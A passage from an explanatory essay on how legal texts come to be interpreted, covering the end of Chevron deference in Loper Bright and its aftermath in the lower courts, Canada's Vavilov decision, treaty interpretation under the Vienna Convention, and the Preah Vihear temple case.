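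Bressman and Stack (2025), in *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright*, checked whether broadband was typical. They found 96 decisions between 2004 and 2024 in which the D.C. Circuit had upheld an agency's reading at step two, all involving rules made by notice and comment. In each, the court had found the statute ambiguous, which left the agency free to choose another reading. Agencies later amended most of the rules but reversed only three of the readings the court had upheld.

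One of the three was the Commission's 2024 decision to reclassify broadband. In another, the Labor Department changed its view on whether certain bodies made up of public-sector unions had to file financial reports. The third concerned a requirement that some college programmes prepare students for "gainful employment". The Education Department had used graduates' debts to test this. It dropped the test in 2019 under Donald Trump and restored it in 2023 under Joe Biden.

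The study counts a new reading as a reversal only if it is wholly inconsistent with the old one, so it leaves out some large changes. The Fish and Wildlife Service removed the gray wolf from the endangered species list in some states, later removed it almost everywhere, and then put it back in most states after a court order. Bressman and Stack don't count any of this, because the service never gave up its view that it could remove part of a species from the list. A rancher or a conservationist might still reasonably feel that the law had changed.

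The study also tracks readings only after a court has approved them. The EPA switched from the dual definition to the bubble before the Supreme Court ruled, so a study built this way would have missed the reversal that produced the doctrine. Rules that the court upheld near the end of the period had little time to change. The study also covers only one court and one kind of rule, whereas Gorsuch's 2016 complaint arose from an immigration case that did not involve notice-and-comment rulemaking.

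Even so, three reversals in 96 decisions is evidence against constant upheaval. Bressman and Stack argue that reversals are rare because rules are expensive to make and an agency that has won in court has little reason to start again. An agency must also give good reasons for a change, and more detailed ones if people have relied on the old policy. The EPA has never formally rescinded the reading it defended in Chevron.

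This kind of stability helps companies plan investments, but it does not show that deference gave agencies little power. If an agency's first reading usually lasts, the choice of that reading matters more. The broadband reversals drew attention because everyone could see the Commission making law. An agency that chose one of two reasonable readings in 2006 and kept it for eighteen years decided just as much, though it drew less attention.

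### Who pays for the monitor?

The case that ended Chevron deference arose from the Atlantic herring fishery. The Magnuson-Stevens Act, the federal fisheries statute, allows regulators to require fishing boats to carry observers who collect data for conservation. The Act makes three groups pay for the observers: foreign vessels, boats in certain quota programmes, and boats in the North Pacific fisheries. For the last two, it caps the fees at 2% or 3% of the value of the catch. It does not specify who pays for observers on Atlantic herring boats.

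The government once paid for observers on fishing boats. In 2020 the National Marine Fisheries Service approved a rule that aimed to put observers on half the trips by boats with certain permits, and required owners to hire an observer whenever the government declined to provide one. The service estimated that this would cost up to $710 a day, enough to cut an owner's annual returns by as much as 20%. Loper Bright Enterprises and other family fishing businesses sued.

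Both sides had a reasonable reading of the Act. The fishermen could argue that Congress had required three other groups to pay for observers, and capped the amount for two of them, so its silence on herring boats meant that they could not be made to pay. The service could argue that businesses ordinarily bear the cost of complying with regulations, so its power to require observers included the power to make owners pay for them. The D.C. Circuit found the Act not "wholly unambiguous" and deferred to the service by two votes to one. In a parallel case, the First Circuit also upheld the rule, without saying which step of Chevron its decision rested on.

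The Supreme Court agreed to consider only whether to keep Chevron. On 28 June 2024 it overruled the doctrine by six votes to three, though Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson took no part in one of the two cases. It sent both cases back to the lower courts without deciding who had to pay.

### The majority's case

Chief Justice John Roberts relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general statute on how agencies act and how courts review them. Section 706 requires the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". It also requires judges to defer to an agency's policy choices and findings of fact, but has no such requirement for questions of law. Roberts concluded that Congress had left those questions to the courts, as he believed American practice always had.

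Roberts also rejected the idea that an ambiguity is an implied delegation. Congress may leave a phrase unclear because it failed to foresee a problem or could not find precise enough words, and many ambiguities, perhaps most, are accidents. Courts often meet unclear statutes in cases without any agency, and they work out the best reading rather than treat the ambiguity as a grant of power to one of the parties. Roberts saw no reason to do otherwise when one of the parties is an agency, and wrote of an agency's reading that "if it is not the best, it is not permissible".

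The majority also argued from experience with the doctrine. Judges had never agreed on how unclear a statute must be to count as ambiguous, even though that finding decided most cases. The Court had added so many conditions that some judges avoided Chevron altogether. And an ambiguity, whatever its cause, let agencies keep changing their positions. The majority cited no figures for how often agencies had done so, and Bressman and Stack's study, published eighteen months later, suggests that the majority overstated the problem of changing positions.

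The ruling left agencies with some interpretive power. Judges may still give weight to an agency's view under Skidmore, particularly if the agency formed it soon after the statute passed and has held to it since. Congress may also delegate power to an agency by telling it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Courts then determine the limits of the delegation and check that the agency has reasoned properly within them. Earlier rulings that upheld particular agency actions under Chevron, including Chevron's own ruling on the bubble, remained precedents.

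### Kagan's dissent

Kagan began with examples of questions that she thought Congress clearly had not settled when it chose the words of a statute. The Food and Drug Administration regulates "proteins", and somebody has to decide how long or orderly a chain of amino acids must be to count as one. The Fish and Wildlife Service protects "distinct" populations of a species, which raised the question of whether the western gray squirrels of Washington State were distinct because they lived apart from the others, even though their genes were much the same. Congress ordered a "substantial restoration of the natural quiet" in the Grand Canyon, and an agency had to turn that into rules about aircraft.

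In such cases, she argued, the statute does not settle the question even after a judge has used every legal tool. Someone must then choose, and Congress would usually want the agency to do it, because agencies employ scientists, know how the parts of a regulatory scheme fit together, and answer to the President for their policies. She accepted that many ambiguities are accidental but thought this did not matter. Legislators know that whatever they draft will have gaps, so the law needs a default rule about who fills them, and Congress can change that rule whenever it likes. In forty years of writing statutes while Chevron was in force, Congress had opted out only twice, as far as she knew.

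She also disputed the majority's reading of section 706, arguing that the section does not tell judges how closely to review an agency's interpretation, and that a judge who rules a reading reasonable has still decided a question of law. Both sides accepted that the 1946 Act restated existing practice. Kagan pointed to Supreme Court decisions from the years just before it, including a 1944 decision that deferred to a labour board's finding that newsboys were "employees". Roberts answered that the board had applied a legal term to particular facts, and that the Court had not deferred consistently even in such cases. Kagan replied that a body that decides whether newsboys are employees is deciding what "employee" means.

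Kagan has the stronger argument here. Applying a term to a doubtful case is one of the main ways to give it meaning, as the example of the fork-tailed sea bass showed. And if practice before 1946 was as inconsistent as Roberts described, a statute that restated it can hardly have prohibited deference. The majority is more convincing when it denies that ambiguity shows what Congress wanted. Kagan's presumption is a sensible guess about how legislators would want to divide the work, but it is still a guess, and under Chevron it shifted a great deal of power from courts to agencies.

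### Two ideas of interpretation

In the majority's view, interpreting a statute means finding its single best meaning, which was fixed on the day it was enacted, and judges are trained to do this. An agency may help them, but its preferences have no bearing on what the statute means. Roberts therefore denied that resolving an ambiguity is policymaking. On this view, Chevron had let agencies replace the law with something else, and ending it gave judges back a task that had always been theirs.

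In Kagan's view, interpretation ends when the legal tools no longer settle what a statute means. Someone must then choose among readings that the statute permits equally, much as within Kelsen's frame, and this is still a choice even if it is called interpretation. If she is right, Loper Bright could not abolish the lawmaking that agencies did under Chevron, only move it to the courts. She accused the majority of making itself "the country's administrative czar".

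Roberts's strongest point is that judges in every other field of law resolve unclear statutes without an agency to defer to. But having to reach an answer does not guarantee that one answer is best. Judges who must decide whether a "source" of pollution is a single boiler or the whole refinery will choose one, and may give excellent reasons, without having found an answer that Congress put in the statute in 1977.

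The two sides are closer than their language suggests. The majority accepts that a statute can leave a choice to an agency if its best reading is that Congress delegated one. They disagree about what shows delegation. Kagan would presume it when a statute that an agency administers has a gap, whereas the majority wants evidence in the statute itself. The majority did not address her Grand Canyon example, and its test does not make the answer obvious. If "substantial restoration" is a flexible phrase like "reasonable", the aviation regulator may decide how many flights a day are too many. If it isn't, a judge has to find the phrase's single best meaning.

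## Where did the power to interpret go after Loper Bright?

Loper Bright gave courts final authority over what unclear statutes mean, but it did not give them every decision agencies used to make. A court looking for a statute's best reading may conclude that Congress left the choice to an agency, and it may also find the agency's view persuasive. How much power agencies have kept depends on how often courts do either.

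### Three ways agencies keep some influence

Agencies most clearly keep the power to interpret under express delegation, where Congress tells an agency to define a term. The U.S. Supreme Court (2024) gave the example of federal wage law, which exempts some workers who provide "companionship services" to people too old or infirm to care for themselves. The law tells the Secretary of Labor to define those terms by regulation. A judge who would define companionship differently must still accept the Secretary's definition if it is reasonable.

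Congress can also use an open term. The Clean Air Act directs the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate power plants if it finds this "appropriate and necessary", which leaves the agency to decide what is appropriate. Judges set the limits on that discretion, some of them procedural. In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit threw out a labour board's order against a bourbon distillery because the board had created the sweeping policy behind it in a single case instead of through rulemaking. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *March–April Circuit Court Round-Up* (2026) includes the ruling. The foundation campaigns for limited government, and Ryan Mulvey, who wrote the round-up, was lead counsel in Loper Bright.

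Agencies can also persuade courts. In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), workers at a Texas meatpacking plant claimed overtime for nights spent on the premises waiting for fire alarms. The lower courts held that waiting could not count as work, but the Supreme Court disagreed and sent the case back. The official who administered the overtime law had suggested counting the waiting time but leaving out meals and sleep. His view did not bind the judges, but the Court thought it deserved weight because he had dealt with many more workplaces than they had. Loper Bright kept this rule and added that an agency's view may be especially informative where it rests on facts within the agency's expertise.

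Judges can accept an agency's interpretation for different reasons. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission decided that mobile phone users could count as "residential" subscribers, who can join a national register to stop telemarketers from contacting them. *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025) describes how trial courts handled the question in 2024. A New York court read the statute for itself and agreed with the Commission. A California court also agreed, but relied on the Commission's expertise and the discretion Congress had given it.

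### The appeals courts disagree about Skidmore

The Ninth Circuit has given Skidmore the most force. In *Lopez v. Garland* (2024), a panel held that the Board of Immigration Appeals was "entitled" to Skidmore deference on which thefts are crimes of "moral turpitude", a category that can lead to deportation. According to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron’s End* (2025), the law professor Michael Kagan objected that the panel had adopted the board's reading without working out the best one itself.

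The Fourth Circuit followed *Lopez* in a similar case in April 2025. Three months earlier it had overturned a lower court's decision because the judge had not considered how persuasive the Bureau of Prisons' reading of a sentencing law was. Judges in that circuit apparently have to weigh an agency's view, even if they reject it.

The Fifth Circuit doubts that Skidmore ever changes a result. Its judges reasoned in 2024 that a court must adopt the best reading whether or not the agency agrees with it. This argument assumes that the judge already knows which reading is best. A judge who is torn between two readings can sensibly treat an experienced agency's long-held view as evidence for one of them. But a judge who adopts the agency's reading without further analysis, as Kagan thinks the *Lopez* panel did, has not decided which reading is best, as Loper Bright requires.

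Most courts have not followed the Ninth Circuit, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026). The Supreme Court hasn't settled the matter. Eric Bolinder, another law professor, argued against the government at an earlier stage of Loper Bright. He thinks the Court used Skidmore without citing it when it upheld regulations on home-assembled "ghost guns" in March 2025.

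### Law or discretion?

Under Chevron, courts gave agencies some deference on questions of law as well as on questions of policy and fact, so how a court classified a question often made little difference. The classification now makes a large difference, because courts decide questions of law independently but still defer on policy and fact.

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway that the Surface Transportation Board had approved to carry oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The National Environmental Policy Act required a "detailed" statement of the project's environmental effects, and the board produced one of more than 3,600 pages. The statement did not fully analyse the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage, and the D.C. Circuit set the approval aside.

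The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, said that the meaning of "detailed" is a question of law for courts. But he said that whether a particular statement is detailed enough depends on facts and predictions, on which courts owe the agency substantial deference. In the same opinion, the Court decided without deference that the Act does not require an agency to study separate drilling and refining projects.

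*National Environmental Policy Act* (2025), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, objects that the majority in Seven County spent only a few sentences on whether the question before it was one of law or agency discretion. The justices could have decided for themselves what the "detailed statement" required by the Act must contain, and the comment warns that they can now choose how much deference an agency gets, statute by statute. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Seven County v. Eagle County* treats the decision as an ordinary use of Loper Bright's distinction between interpreting a statute and exercising discretion under it.

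The Harvard comment has the stronger argument, although judges are badly placed to say how many pages on wetlands are enough. The ruling did not bring Chevron back, since Chevron never covered this Act, which many agencies apply. But an agency that decides a statement is detailed enough also partly decides what "detailed" requires, much as the labour board gave meaning to "employee" when it ruled on newsboys. Courts now choose which of these decisions to call discretion, so they set the terms on which agencies keep their remaining interpretive power.

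A month later, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson Corporation*, the Court took power away from agencies more directly. A chiropractic practice had sued McKesson, a medical supplier, over unsolicited fax advertisements. The Federal Communications Commission then ruled that the statute behind the suit did not cover faxes received through online services. A separate statute, the Hobbs Act, lets only appeals courts determine the validity of certain Commission orders, and the trial judge concluded that he had to follow the ruling. The justices rejected that conclusion by six votes to three. According to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*, they held that trial courts in civil enforcement cases must interpret the statute independently, with appropriate respect for the agency's view. An agency's order can therefore remain in force while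 a trial court in one case reads the statute differently.

Meanwhile, presidents gained more control over the discretion that agencies still have. *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure* (Totenberg, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Court struck down most of the limits that had protected regulatory agencies' independence. When Congress tells a formerly independent agency to do what is "reasonable", the President now has much more say in what that means.

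### How often agencies win now

Craig studied court decisions from the first six months after Loper Bright, including all 111 appeals court decisions that cited the case, the 121 trial court decisions that seriously discussed it, and smaller numbers from state courts and the Supreme Court. When challengers attacked new federal rules directly, courts blocked the rules or sent them back in 31 decisions and fully upheld them in six, a failure rate of 83.8%. But agencies won 71% of the cases about orders, such as permits and enforcement decisions, and 62.8% of all civil cases in the lower federal courts.

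The figure for new rules is less dramatic than it looks, because 16 of the 31 defeats were preliminary injunctions or stays, which suspend a rule while the case continues. Several decisions also concerned a single Education Department rule on gender identity in schools. Craig believes many of the rules would have been in trouble even without Loper Bright.

Goodwin and Holm (2026) covered a longer period in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, written for the Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank that favours strong regulation. They examined 91 lower court cases from the first 14 months and counted a case as an agency win whenever the court agreed with the agency's reading of the statute, even if it struck the rule down for another reason. Agencies won 57% of the cases.

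| How the court resolved the statutory question | Cases | Agency wins |
|---|---|---|
| A Chevron-era precedent settled it | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| The court found the statute unambiguous | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| The statute gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| The court worked out the best reading | 49 | 27 (55%) |
| All cases | 91 | 52 (57%) |

Agencies that persuade a court that they have discretion win 89% of the time, almost as often as they did at Chevron's second step, where Barnett and Walker found a rate of 93.8%. Strong deference has therefore survived, but courts now find discretion in only about a fifth of cases, whereas roughly 70% of Chevron cases reached the second step. Judges may be more willing to find discretion when they already like what the agency did, so the 89% probably overstates how much the finding itself helps.

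Skidmore seems to have made little difference. Courts used some part of it in 15 of the 49 cases in the table's fourth row. Agencies won eight of those 15 (53%) and 19 of the other 34 (56%). In a few cases judges used Skidmore against an agency, for example because the agency had departed from its past practice.

Goodwin and Holm compare the 57% agency win rate they found with rates above 70% under Chevron, which probably exaggerates the decline. The older figures cover only cases in which judges chose to apply Chevron. The 91 new cases may include many that would once have been decided under Skidmore or without deference, and agencies won such cases less often.

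The Justice Department describes a smaller change. Lindsay Clayton, one of its tax litigators, told a conference in January 2026 that agencies were winning around 60% of cases and that the rates were "pretty consistent", according to Shaw's *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg ‘Tsunami’* (2026). Her department defends agencies in court and has an interest in reporting that little has changed, but her number is close to Goodwin and Holm's. It is also close to the old Skidmore rate of 56% and well below the Chevron rate of 77%, so the disagreement is mostly about which earlier rate to compare it with.

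The two advocacy groups also agree on the 57% but interpret it in opposite ways. Goodwin has called Loper Bright "anti-democratic". The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, in its July 2026 reply, argues that Chevron had encouraged agencies to exceed their authority, and takes the lower rate as a sign that courts are doing their job again. The win rate cannot show which side is right, because it falls by the same amount whether a court rejects a good reading or a bad one. It also depends on which readings agencies try, and they may have become more careful. A Treasury lawyer at the same conference as Clayton said that his department now explains its legal authority at the start of a new regulation.

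### Old readings that outlast Chevron

An agency's reading of a statute can survive the end of Chevron if a court has already upheld it. Courts generally stand by their earlier decisions on what a statute allows, even ones they now think mistaken, partly because Congress can amend the statute if it disagrees. Chief Justice Roberts applied this principle to rulings made under Chevron. He wrote that a court's reliance on Chevron is at most a reason to think it decided the case wrongly, and that a wrong decision is not enough to overrule a precedent about a statute.

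Companies can therefore still rely on the EPA's bubble, even though the Supreme Court found it only permissible and never the best reading.

It is less clear what the old rulings protect. If they protect only the rule that a court upheld, the EPA could go back to counting each boiler separately, provided it persuaded a court that this was the best reading of the statute. If they protect the interpretation behind that rule, the agency may have to keep a reading that Chevron had left it free to change. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation adds that Roberts did not make clear whether he meant appeals court precedents as well as the Supreme Court's.

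Wildlife law may show where the power went. In *Babbitt v. Sweet Home* (1995), the Supreme Court upheld a regulation that defined "harm" to an endangered animal to include destroying its habitat, if that actually kills or injures wildlife. The Trump administration argued in a 2026 rulemaking that this precedent leaves room for other readings. Stevenson (2026) reported in *Trump bets Chevron’s fall lets him rewrite rules for imperiled wildlife* that one of the administration's biggest environmental rollbacks is at risk if the courts disagree with its view of what Chevron's end permits.

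### Canada kept review for reasonableness

Canada's Supreme Court faced a similar choice in *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019) and made the opposite one. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies who were living under false Canadian names. Nearly everyone born in Canada is a citizen, but the Citizenship Act makes an exception for children of diplomats and of any "other representative or employee in Canada of a foreign government". The Registrar of Citizenship decided that his parents were such employees and cancelled Vavilov's citizenship.

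The judges held that courts should normally ask whether an official's decision is reasonable, including when the official interprets a statute. A judge starts from the official's reasons and checks whether they justify the result in light of the statute's text, context and purpose, rather than first working out the right answer and comparing the official's decision with it. Courts still decide for themselves on constitutional questions, general legal questions of central importance to the legal system, the boundaries between tribunals' authority, and legal questions where the legislature has provided for an appeal to the courts.

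Vavilov kept his citizenship because the Registrar had not addressed strong arguments that the exception covered only people with diplomatic immunity, such as its close connection to international law on diplomats. Reasonableness review can therefore be demanding. In one respect it is stricter than Chevron was, because a defensible reading may fail if the official's reasons for it are poor.

The Canadian judges inferred deference from the legislature's decision to give the task to an official. Justice Elena Kagan defended a similar presumption in her Loper Bright dissent, and Canadian legislatures can reverse it by providing for an appeal. One drawback is that two tribunals may reasonably give the same provision different meanings. The Canadian judges knew this but did not think it justified deciding every such question themselves.

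### What the reallocation changed

Loper Bright gave American courts the final say on what statutes mean, but agencies did not always lose as a result. *KC Transport*, a D.C. Circuit case, concerned whether a workshop for trucks that served mining companies could be a "mine" under a federal safety statute. Under Chevron, the judges refused to defer to the Secretary of Labor, who had overlooked parts of the text, and sent the matter back. After Loper Bright, the same panel had to answer the question itself, and in April 2026 it held that the Secretary's reading was the best one.

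The Secretary's victory also limits the agency. Once a court has declared one reading of a statute the best, the agency can no longer adopt a different one, as it could under Chevron, unless a court overrules the decision or Congress changes the statute. This is true whether the agency won or lost the case. Bressman and Stack found that agencies rarely reversed readings that courts had upheld, so losing that freedom may matter little for settled rules. It matters more when an agency must apply an old statute to a problem its drafters never imagined, because the first court to rule may settle the answer before anybody knows how well it works.

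Interpretive power has also become more scattered, because an appeals court's reading binds only the courts below it, while an agency's regulation applied nationwide. In March 2026 the Eighth Circuit joined the Fifth in accepting the Trump administration's view that immigration law denies bond hearings to people who entered the country unlawfully and already live there. Other courts read the same words differently, so until the Supreme Court or Congress settles the question, a detained person's right to ask for release depends on where the government holds them.

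## When does the way a treaty is applied change what it requires?

Few treaties have a court that can impose its reading on the parties, as American courts can on agencies. The parties usually interpret a treaty themselves, often without stating their interpretation, through how they measure fish, draw borders or issue permits. The other parties either object or say nothing. Under international law, some of this conduct can help settle what the treaty means, so a state can end up with duties, or a border, that it never expressly accepted.

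### Agreement, practice and amendment

The main rules for interpreting treaties are in Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of legal experts that drafted the Convention, also regards these rules as customary law, meaning rules that states follow because they consider them obligatory. The rules therefore also apply to states that never joined the Convention and to treaties older than it.

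Under Article 31, an interpreter reads a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter must also take into account any subsequent agreement between the parties about how to interpret or apply the treaty, and any subsequent practice in applying it that establishes the parties' agreement on what it means.

Suppose two states sign a treaty that sets a 35-centimetre minimum length for sea bass but does not say where on the tail to stop measuring. If their ministers later sign a note saying that length runs to the fork of the tail, that note is a subsequent agreement. If they sign nothing, but both fisheries offices measure to the fork for ten years and each government knows and accepts what the other does, that is subsequent practice that shows agreement. If only one state measures to the fork, its conduct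 falls under Article 32, as does the record of the negotiations. An interpreter may use Article 32 material to confirm a meaning already reached under Article 31, or to find one where Article 31 leaves the text ambiguous or produces an absurd result.

The Commission calls the ministers' note and the shared practice "authentic" means of interpretation, because both come from the parties. Under Article 31, an interpreter considers the parties' agreed reading together with the text, the context and the purpose, so that reading is not conclusive in the way Justinian's answers were. The Commission declined to say that the agreed reading always prevails. Parties who want that result can write it into the treaty. The North American Free Trade Agreement, for example, empowered a commission of the three governments to issue interpretations that bound arbitrators.

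Under Article 39 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties can amend a treaty by agreement, generally through the same steps as making one. Article 40 sets rules for amending treaties with many parties, which apply unless the treaty has its own procedure. Whoever proposes an amendment must notify every contracting state, and each has the right to help decide how to respond and to help negotiate any amendment. The amended text binds only the states that join it, and the others keep their rights and duties under the original.

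An agreed reading needs no notice or ratification. In theory it changes nothing, since the parties are only stating what their treaty already meant.

### The article that the 1968 conference dropped

The Commission originally wanted to join the two sets of rules. Article 38 of its 1966 draft provided that practice could modify a treaty if it established the parties' agreement to do so. There was some authority for this in an arbitration about airline routes a few years earlier, where the tribunal had treated the conduct of France and the United States as a possible source of changes to their agreement, as well as a guide to its meaning.

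Delegates at the Vienna conference in 1968 deleted the article by 53 votes to 15, with 26 abstentions. Opponents feared it would make treaties unstable and let officials' routine conduct change commitments that a parliament had approved. Its defenders thought it described what already happened, and that no party could complain about a change they had all accepted.

The vote did not prohibit states from modifying a treaty through practice. Article 3 of the Convention preserves the legal force of unwritten agreements, which include tacit agreements to change a treaty. But the delegates removed the provision that states could have cited to say openly that their practice had changed the treaty. A government that wants the law to follow its practice, and a court that agrees with it, now have good reason to call the change an interpretation.

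### The Commission's conclusions of 2018

Fifty years after that vote, the International Law Commission adopted 13 conclusions on later agreements and practice. The UN General Assembly took note of them that December and brought them to the attention of states, according to the Commission's guide to its work. The conclusions are guidance and do not bind anyone by themselves.

They allow a state's practice to include anything it does in applying the treaty, whether through its government, legislature, courts or some other public function. They set no minimum rank for officials, so both a minister's letter and a fisheries officer's measurements can count. The conduct of companies, campaign groups and other private actors does not count as practice, though it may help an interpreter assess what the parties did.

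Conduct also has to reveal a position on what the treaty means. The commentary in the 2014 version of the International Law Commission's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* describes interpretation as a mental process and application as conduct, and says that applying a treaty almost always involves some interpretation. But it also says that a state may apply a treaty in one way without believing that no other way is lawful. An office that lets 34-centimetre bass through, for example, may be short of staff. The parties also take no position on meaning if they merely agree to suspend a rule temporarily or to adopt a practical arrangement that leaves their dispute open.

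An agreed reading requires a common understanding that the parties are aware of and accept. If two governments both measure to the fork but neither knows that the other does, they have the same practice but no agreement. Not every party has to act. Silence may count as acceptance "when the circumstances call for some reaction", and lawyers call such silence acquiescence. The weight of an agreed practice depends on how clear and specific it is, and on whether and how the parties repeat it.

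The Commission was more cautious about expert bodies set up by treaties, such as the committees that monitor human rights treaties, whose members are specialists serving in a personal capacity. Such a body's interpretation may prompt the parties to agree, but nobody may presume that a state's silence means acceptance. This is sensible, since governments could hardly answer every report that every committee publishes.

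A conference of states parties is different because its members are the parties themselves, meeting to review or carry out their treaty. But its decision counts as an agreed reading only insofar as it expresses agreement in substance about what the treaty means. Adoption by consensus, where nobody formally objects, does not prove such agreement, because delegates let decisions pass for many reasons and many decisions only offer states a range of practical options.

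The Commission presumes that parties who agree on a reading of their treaty, or practise one, intend to interpret the treaty and not to amend it. It adds that states have not generally recognised a power to amend by practice. Read cautiously, this limits practice to choosing among the meanings that the words allow. But if everything the parties jointly do counts as interpretation, the presumption also lets them move a long way from the text without anyone having to call it an amendment.

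The Commission did not quite choose between these. In 2014 Georg Nolte, the German lawyer who led the project, proposed a sentence stating that the scope for interpreting a treaty through later agreement and practice "may be wide". His colleagues left that sentence out but kept another under which practice may widen the range of possible interpretations.

### A watershed and a map

The best-known example of practice prevailing over a treaty's words is a border dispute between Cambodia and Thailand. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court for disputes between states, decided it in *Case concerning the Temple of Preah Vihear* (1962).

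The ancient, partly ruined temple of Preah Vihear stands at the tip of a high promontory in the Dangrek mountains. A cliff drops to the Cambodian plain in the south, and the ground slopes gently into Thailand in the north. The temple would be in Thailand if the border followed the cliff edge, and in Cambodia if it ran north of the promontory.

In 1904 Siam, as Thailand was then called, signed a boundary treaty with France, which conducted Cambodia's foreign relations. Article 1 placed this part of the border on the watershed, the line that separates land draining into one river system from land draining into another. Article 3 assigned a commission of French and Siamese officers to fix the exact border. The treaty did not mention the temple.

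The mixed commission started this stretch in December 1906. Its two presidents travelled along the mountains and visited the temple, while Captain Oum, a Cambodian in French service, set out to survey the eastern range. By the time his provisional maps were ready the following March, the commission's French president was busy negotiating a new boundary treaty. He postponed the meeting where the officers were to discuss the maps, and it never took place.

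Siam lacked the means to make modern maps and had asked French officers to do it. Four of them completed eleven sheets in late 1907, and a Paris firm printed about 160 sets. One sheet, whose title attributed it to the delimitation commission, showed the border running north of the whole promontory, with the temple on the Cambodian side. The Siamese legation in Paris received 50 sets in 1908. Prince Damrong, the interior minister, thanked the French minister in Bangkok and asked for fifteen more for his provincial governors.

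Nobody in the Siamese government objected, then or for decades afterwards. Siam surveyed the area itself in 1934–35 and concluded that the map departed from the watershed. Two years later its survey department printed a map that still showed the temple in Cambodia, and the government signed a treaty with France that confirmed the existing borders. In 1947 a conciliation commission invited Thailand to complain about its borders with French Indochina. Thailand complained about several regions, left out Preah Vihear, and filed a map that showed the temple in Cambodia.

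Thailand did post a guard at the temple from 1940. France sent four diplomatic notes about the Thai keepers there in 1949 and 1950, and Thailand answered none of them. Cambodia, independent from 1953, had little more success. Thailand first openly questioned the map during talks in 1958, and Cambodia went to the Court the next year.

### Why the map prevailed

The judges accepted Thailand's first argument, that the map was not binding when it was printed because the mixed commission had never approved it. But the two governments were free to adopt the map themselves, so the judges had to decide whether they had done so.

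By nine votes to three, the Court held that they had. France had openly delivered the map as the result of the joint border work, and if Siam disagreed, it had to react within a reasonable time. The judges cited a Latin maxim that people who stay silent appear to consent if they should have spoken and could have. They also relied on Siam's conduct, since Damrong had asked for extra copies of the map.

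Thailand replied that it had accepted the map only because it wrongly believed that the line followed the watershed. The judges answered that a state cannot escape its consent by pleading an error it could have avoided. Members of the mixed commission had received the map, and anyone who thought the border ran along the cliff could see that the printed line did not. Thailand's defence also conflicted with its claim to have acted as the temple's owner throughout, which it could hardly have done in good faith while believing that an accurate map put the temple in Cambodia.

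The judges added that even if there were doubt about whether Siam accepted the map in 1908, Thailand could no longer deny having agreed to it. Thailand had enjoyed the benefits of the same settlement for fifty years, including a stable border, and France and Cambodia had relied on its acceptance. This argument depends only on how Thailand behaved afterwards, not on what Siam's ministers thought when the map arrived.

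The judges reasoned that the map could override Article 1 because the parties had adopted an interpretation of the whole settlement that caused the map line "to prevail over the relevant clause of the treaty". They believed they would have reached the same result without the parties' acceptance of the map. France and Siam could have named the watershed and stopped there, but they also ordered a survey, presumably because they wanted a border that nobody could reopen whenever somebody found a mistake. On this view, the drawn line mattered more than the watershed, which was a convenient description, so the Court never decided where the watershed ran.

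### The dissents

Wellington Koo (1962), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Wellington Koo*, reviewed the minutes of the mixed commission, whose members had agreed to explore the ground, survey it, and then discuss and fix the border, which would become final once both sides had signed the map. They never reached that last stage for the Dangrek. Koo also doubted that the map had given Siam much warning. At a scale of 1:200,000, the 500 metres between the printed border and the temple took up 2.5 millimetres, and the temple's symbol was hard to make out among the contour lines.

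Koo also thought the majority had misread Siam's later silences. The committee that worked on the maps in 1909 was concerned with spelling place names in two alphabets. When Prince Damrong visited the temple in 1930, a French official received him in uniform with the French flag flying. The majority saw this as an assertion of sovereignty that Siam had to answer. Damrong's daughter explained that Siamese officials expected any protest to give France an excuse to seize more territory. Koo found this natural, given how colonial powers had treated Asian states.

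Spender (1962), in *Dissenting Opinion of Sir Percy Spender*, argued against the idea that the parties had agreed to depart from the watershed as the border. He would infer such an agreement from conduct only if the facts proved it conclusively. France had sent the same map to outsiders, which suggests that it was not offering a contract by sending it. A survey expert testified that the mapmakers drew the border by following the contour lines, and Spender accepted that the contours were wrong. On his reading, the French had tried to draw the watershed and made a mistake. As late as 1949, France described the border as the watershed and the map as an accurate picture of it, without mentioning any agreement to depart from it.

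Spender also denied that France had relied on Siam's silence, arguing that it had relied on its own surveyors. Siam depended on France for maps, and a 1909 letter from the French minister showed that France wanted it to stay dependent. Spender thought the Court had stretched acquiescence to give Cambodia land that the treaty gave to Thailand. Moreno Quintana (1962), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Moreno Quintana*, also concluded that the land belonged to Thailand. Sixty years later, *The Incident of 1911* (Roth, 2023) reopened the argument about what Siam had accepted.

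For 1908, Spender has the better case. If both governments believed that the map followed the watershed, neither can have agreed to replace the watershed. The majority could reply that they had agreed to accept the result of the border work, mistakes included, as players accept the rulings of Hart's scorer. But the treaty gave the scorer's role to the mixed commission, which never ruled. The line came from survey officers who, both sides accepted, had no power to decide where the border lay.

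The majority has a stronger case for the years after 1935, when Thailand believed it had found the error. Fear of France may explain why Thailand said nothing in 1937, but not why it said nothing in 1947, when it was asking the conciliation commission for whole provinces back. Koo thought that a small ruin would have looked out of place among such claims, and that the guard at the temple showed what Thailand thought. The guard may show that Thailand wanted the temple, but after years of unanswered letters, his presence is weak evidence that Thailand had rejected the map.

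Whichever side was right, the effect on the border was large. Nobody amended Article 1, and it still refers to the watershed, but the Court put the border on the printed line whether or not the watershed ran there.

### Resolutions that Japan did not support

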